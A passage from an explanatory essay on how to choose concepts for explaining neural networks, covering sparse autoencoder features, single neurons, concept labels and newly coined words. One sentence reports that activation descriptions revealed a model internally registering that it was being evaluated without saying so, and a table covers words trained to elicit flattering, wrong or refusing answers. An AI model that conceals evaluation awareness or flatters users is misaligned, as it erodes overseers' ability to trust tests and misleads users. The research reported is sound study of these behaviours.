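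Removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, which had few stable features. The scores of automatic feature descriptions did not reliably distinguish the two models, because some features of the random model also scored highly.

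An unstable feature may still carry real information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. They suggest that the runs often divide up the same information along different axes, much as two maps of a town might use different grids. About 8% of the features remained unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

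Stability also doesn't show which dictionary size is right. Every large dictionary might learn "blue square" while every small one learns "blue" and "square", because the same training rule acts on all of them. Stability can show that a feature doesn't depend on the random seed, but the feature may still depend on the method.

### Simplicity and other virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) look for a way to choose between explanations of the same network. In one of their examples, two research teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

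Simplicity is one of the most important criteria for choosing between such vocabularies, and it can be measured in three ways. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is the length of its description given what we already know, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. An explanation can be simpler than another by one measure and less simple by a different one. The dictionary with three colours and three shapes is more parsimonious than the one with nine combinations, but it needs two features to describe a blue square, while the other needs one.

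Simplicity is most useful as a reason to reject explanations that rely on elaborate alignment maps, if we count the map as part of the explanation. An algorithm may take one line to write down, but if it matches a random network only through an eight-layer map, most of the explanation is in the map. Simplicity is often little help in choosing between ordinary explanations. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

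Another virtue is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give explanations a score,

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where accuracy is the probability of the observed data if E is true. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. "The network outputs STOP for red or rusty signs" fails this test if rust makes no difference, because deleting "or rusty" makes the explanation simpler without making it less accurate. But several very different explanations can all be hard to vary, since the test compares each one only with its close neighbours.

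The two explanations of the altered toy network are equally accurate, equally simple and about equally hard to vary. They differ in fruitfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed. To compare them on that, we still have to show the network maroon, so the virtues can help us decide which explanation to test first but can't replace the test.

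### Rivals and differences of grain

Perhaps we shouldn't expect one correct vocabulary. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features a network truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

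This is reasonable for vocabularies that don't contradict each other. Two vocabularies differ only in grain if the values of one fix the values of the other and if the explanations built on them agree about every input and intervention that both can describe. Suppose the altered toy network has one unit for "red" and another for "scarlet or cyan", and outputs STOP when the two match. We can also describe its state as "crimson", "cyan" or "neither", and say that it outputs STOP for "neither". Both descriptions are true, and the first fixes the second. The second leaves out only the difference between scarlet and green, which doesn't affect the output.

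Two vocabularies can carry the same information. If one describes colour and shape separately and the other names each of the nine combinations, anyone who knows the colour and shape knows the combination, and vice versa. Explanations that use these vocabularies can still conflict about how the network works. It might handle colour and shape separately, or it might respond only to complete combinations. Changing only the colour in the network's internal representation could show which explanation is right.

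Two explanations are rivals if they predict different results for some input or intervention, even one nobody has tried. "Red" and "octagon" are rival explanations of the sign network because they predict different results for a round red sign, although they predict the same result for every sign in the data. Similarly, the explanation that Llama adds by using the carried digit in those two directions has a rival explanation, that it adds without using those directions. Both are compatible with the successful swaps, but they predict different results when someone removes the directions.

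If two explanations made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, Woodward's reply to Baumgartner would apply. There would be no causal difference between them, and we could choose whichever was more convenient. But the tests in use cover only a small part of those cases. The theorem about alignment maps, for example, covers only swaps, so two vocabularies with perfect scores may still give different predictions about what happens when someone sets an activation to a value they choose.

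## Must the concepts be ones that people already have?

New inputs and further interventions can rule out some vocabularies, but a concept doesn't pass these tests more easily because people have a word for it. The altered toy network outputs STOP only for scarlet and green, so the single concept that fits it best is "scarlet or green", which English has no word for. English does have a word for red, but someone who knows only whether the colour is red will predict this network's output correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing.

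With four colours, we can get around the missing word by listing the colours. That doesn't work if a concept covers millions of inputs and we can't see what they have in common. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a researcher who has never heard of entropy, which in physics is roughly a measure of disorder, and who studies a neuron that tracks it. The neuron becomes more active when a system gets warmer or when two separate gases mix. The researcher would probably conclude that it responds to several unrelated things, when it responds to one thing that the researcher has no concept of.

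### Concepts that people choose

If people choose the concepts, others can usually understand the explanation, but it can include only concepts that somebody thought of. TCAV is the classic case, because it scores whichever concepts the user supplies. Someone who tested the altered toy network for "red", "dark" and "octagonal" would get three scores but no hint to look for "scarlet or green". A low completeness score can show that something is missing from a list, but it can't identify the missing concept.

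People also tend to see their own concepts in a network. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single activation that correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) use this example in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They expect the neuron to differ systematically from sentiment as people understand it, in ways that nobody has yet worked out. They would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder to look for the differences.

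### Concepts that other models label

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, so designers of concept bottleneck models often get the labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. These labels may be wrong. Designers may also use a language model to generate candidate concepts. Neither method supplies concepts that people lack, because both still rely on human words.

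Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three such models with labels from experts. They kept the experts' list of concepts, so only the labels differed. Precision is the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that it finds.

| Labelling model | Artificial shapes: precision, recall | Celebrity faces: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall |
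|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The poor results on the shapes are surprising, since the concepts were simple ones like colours. Debole and colleagues suspect that the labelling models had seen few such artificial images. They also expect larger models to do better, but designers seldom use those for labelling because of the cost.

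The effect on the bottleneck models' decisions varied. On the shapes, two of the four designs that learned from such labels made decisions that looked almost random. But another design, which learns its concepts from CLIP, did nearly as well as a model with expert labels on two of the tasks and better on the third:

| Images | Decision score, expert labels | Decision score, CLIP | Concept score, expert labels | Concept score, CLIP |
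|---|---|---|---|---|
| shapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| faces | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| birds | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Random guessing normally gets 0.5 on this kind of concept score, so 0.25 is odd, and the large gap between the two models is easier to trust than the exact values. A designer who looked only at the models' decisions would think the two vocabularies were about equally good, although one consists largely of familiar words attached to the wrong things.

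A newer method does not need a list of concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, they helped reveal cases where its activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

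This vocabulary is as large as the language, which removes the risk of leaving a concept off the list. But training rewards only the accuracy of the rebuilt activations and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two models could start using some words in a sense that no reader would guess.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary don't depend on what anybody thought to look for, but they vary with the random seed and the size of the dictionary. To measure how much they omit, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check how much worse the language model gets at predicting the next word.

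Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole calculation in features requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

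The damage is easy to miss because researchers often reported it on a scale that makes it look smaller. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and to 10 if we set the layer's activations to zero. The reconstruction then "recovers" (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2) = 97.5% of the performance. But further reductions in error take far more training as a model improves, so the last 2.5% may account for most of the model's training.

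Bushnaq's figure is a rough estimate for dictionaries from 2024. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that prediction error is difficult to convert into computing power, and that autoencoders could be useful anyway. The figure is also an average over every kind of text. A dictionary that loses a lot overall may still contain everything that matters to one decision, just as "red or not" loses the shade but is enough to explain STOP. But because of the loss, we can't assume that a dictionary contains the explanation of a decision.

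### Single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because neurons, the individual units of a network's inner layers, seemed unusable as concepts. Many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise like this, as a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones.

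He and his colleagues examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a similar project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable in 2023, even by the most generous measure.

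If he is right, people can understand many of the network's own concepts but wouldn't have put them on a list. For example, few people would have thought of testing an image classifier for V shapes shared by cats and cars.

A neuron's level of detail may not suit the question, though. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If the question is only why a larger network output "vehicle", its neurons are too specific, and somebody has to group them.

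The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. Newsroom America also reports the reactions of two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

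A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme the following month supports part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

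One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. So whether a neuron seems to have one meaning can depend on whether we look at what activates it or at how it affects the output.

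### How well a short description works

Even if a neuron has a single function, a person needs a description of it that works on new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to a second model. Using only a neuron's description, the second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

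That is an easy test. It is like checking "scarlet" against cyan and green but not crimson, so a description that was much too broad could still pass.

In a second, harder test, they switched a neuron off, which made the language model worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The description captures most of what matters about the neuron's strong activations, but the other 27% of the effect depends on something it leaves out.

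An explanation also has to mention a manageable number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the activations they studied, and the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow an explanation with 286,000 terms, however clear each one is. Explaining one contrast might take far fewer, since these counts cover everything that affects the prediction.

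It isn't clear that neurons are the best units either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a calculation in a language model takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. But for AlexNet, an older image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions that best rebuild the activations, were more complete and easier to understand than neurons.

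Neurons also don't perfectly match the categories people care about. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. A likely reason is that no single neuron responds to exactly the text that people consider harmful.

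### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for such concepts instead of trying to translate them into existing ones. They assume that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016, for instance, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that astonished expert players, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might work in place of a new word, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if we had to describe one every time. A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat". They add that words tend to settle at a useful level of detail. We would almost never need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word that applied to everything would convey nothing. This reason for avoiding both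 extremes differs from the one behind proportionality. A word survives because people can use it in many conversations, which doesn't guarantee that it has the right level of detail for a particular decision.

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, train a new word as follows:

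1. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an ordinary word that has nothing to do with the concept.
2. They collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a blick answer", where "blick" stands for the new word. Each question comes with one response that has the desired property and one typical response that doesn't.
3. They adjust the new word's embedding, and nothing else in the model, to make the first kind of response more likely.

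In symbols, they look for the embedding e that minimises the average of

L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is the request, y⁺ is the response with the property, y⁻ is the typical response, and L is low when the model favours y⁺.

They did this for seven simple properties in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 2,100 training examples for each word. They also asked the model what each new word meant, then replaced the word in the request with the model's description or a one-word synonym. The table gives the change in the model's answers as a percentage of the difference between its usual answers and the training examples.

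| Property | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refuses to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means an average answer of about two sentences. The new words worked well, except the one for long answers. The descriptions were less reliable, and the description of the new word for frequent use of "like" omitted most of that word's effect.

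When asked for synonyms for the one-sentence word, the model also suggested "lack". A request for "a lack answer" means nothing to an English speaker, but it cut the model's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The worry about models describing each other's activations is therefore more than theoretical, because an explanation can consist entirely of English words and still use one of them in a sense that only language models share.

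A model's own words may also describe only part of what goes on inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can report a small set of their internal representations, while a much larger amount of their processing is automatic.

The experiment with seven properties is limited evidence about machine concepts, because all seven were human concepts that the experimenters taught to the model. The 2025 position paper also trained a word for what a model itself rates as a good response, which is closer to the original aim. But both cases show only that the word can control the output. To show that the model uses the concept when nobody says the word, we would still need the kind of tests that distinguished "red" from "octagon".

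A new word can also be empty if it means only "whatever makes this network output STOP". But if we call a sign "blick" when it is scarlet or green, people can learn the word from examples and then predict what the altered toy network will do with the next sign.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can learn at least some machine concepts. Schut and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that plays better than any human, to find concepts that were new to people but that someone could still learn. Earlier researchers had looked for familiar concepts, such as king safety, in chess programs.

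Their pupils were four grandmasters who had each won some kind of world championship title. They learned by solving puzzles based on board positions, without a verbal explanation, and got better at solving them. According to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted from Grace Huckins's book on AI and science, and summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. It is hard to judge how complete that understanding was.

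Four players are too few to show how often this would work, and Schut and colleagues chose these four because they were among the best in the world. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim connect this choice to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond what they can do unaided. An ordinary club player might not understand a concept that a champion can learn from a few puzzles.

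The study also suggests that we can test whether someone has acquired a concept that has no name by giving them new cases and seeing whether they get more of them right. If they do, they have the concept in the sense used here, a way of sorting inputs, even if they can't put it into words.

### Does an explanation have to be intelligible?

One view is that an explanation is inadequate if nobody can understand it. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and calls this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand. Newsroom America reports that he hopes other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into manageable pieces. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim similarly note that researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, but that this hasn't been enough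 to understand the worm.

The other view is that intelligibility is a separate, practical demand. Whether the altered toy network's output depends on "scarlet or green" is a fact about the network, even if nobody has a word for it. If intelligibility were part of adequacy, AlphaZero's reasons for a move would have become better when the grandmasters learned them, although AlphaZero had not changed.

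Woodward distinguishes between an explanation that exists and one that somebody has exhibited. If the behaviour of the stock market follows in principle from fundamental physics, an explanation of it in terms of particles exists, but no economist would accept that fact as an explanation of a crash. Exhibiting an explanation means setting out the factors that the outcome depends on, so that people can see how the outcome would have differed if those factors had been different. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, even though he had helped to create the theory of electrons that presumably implies it. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won the Nobel Prize for exhibiting the explanation.

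Woodward applies proportionality and stability only to explanations that we can exhibit. This gives him a reason to reject the complete list of inputs that give STOP, because nobody will ever exhibit that list, even though it exists and passed all his other tests.

The weights of a network are a harder case, because we have all of them and can write out every multiplication that led to a particular output. This gives us a derivation, but only for one input. To find out whether another input would also have given GO, we would have to run the network again on that input. So a printout of the calculation leaves us closer to Feynman's position than to Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer's.

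An explanation can be exhibited even if people can't follow it. Woodward compares this to mathematics, where producing a proof is objectively different from saying that one exists, even if the proof is too long for anybody to understand. An explanation of a network in terms of a thousand unnamed concepts could therefore count as exhibited if it stated how to compute each concept and how the output depended on them. A program could check the explanation by using it to predict the output for new inputs and by intervening on the concepts.

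The second view seems better, mainly because poor fit and unfamiliarity have different remedies. If a concept doesn't fit the network, teaching it to people won't help, and we need another concept. If it fits but people don't understand it, we can teach it, name it or break it into parts. Someone who treats familiarity as part of adequacy may be tempted to accept a worse fit for the sake of a familiar concept, and end up explaining the altered toy network by "red".

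But a person who asks why a car stopped needs an explanation they can use, and even a correct one doesn't help if they don't understand its concepts. It is reasonable to test first how well the explanation fits the network, using whatever concepts the network seems to use, and then whether the intended readers can apply those concepts to new cases. If we simplify the explanation for them, we should measure what the simpler version gets wrong and tell them.
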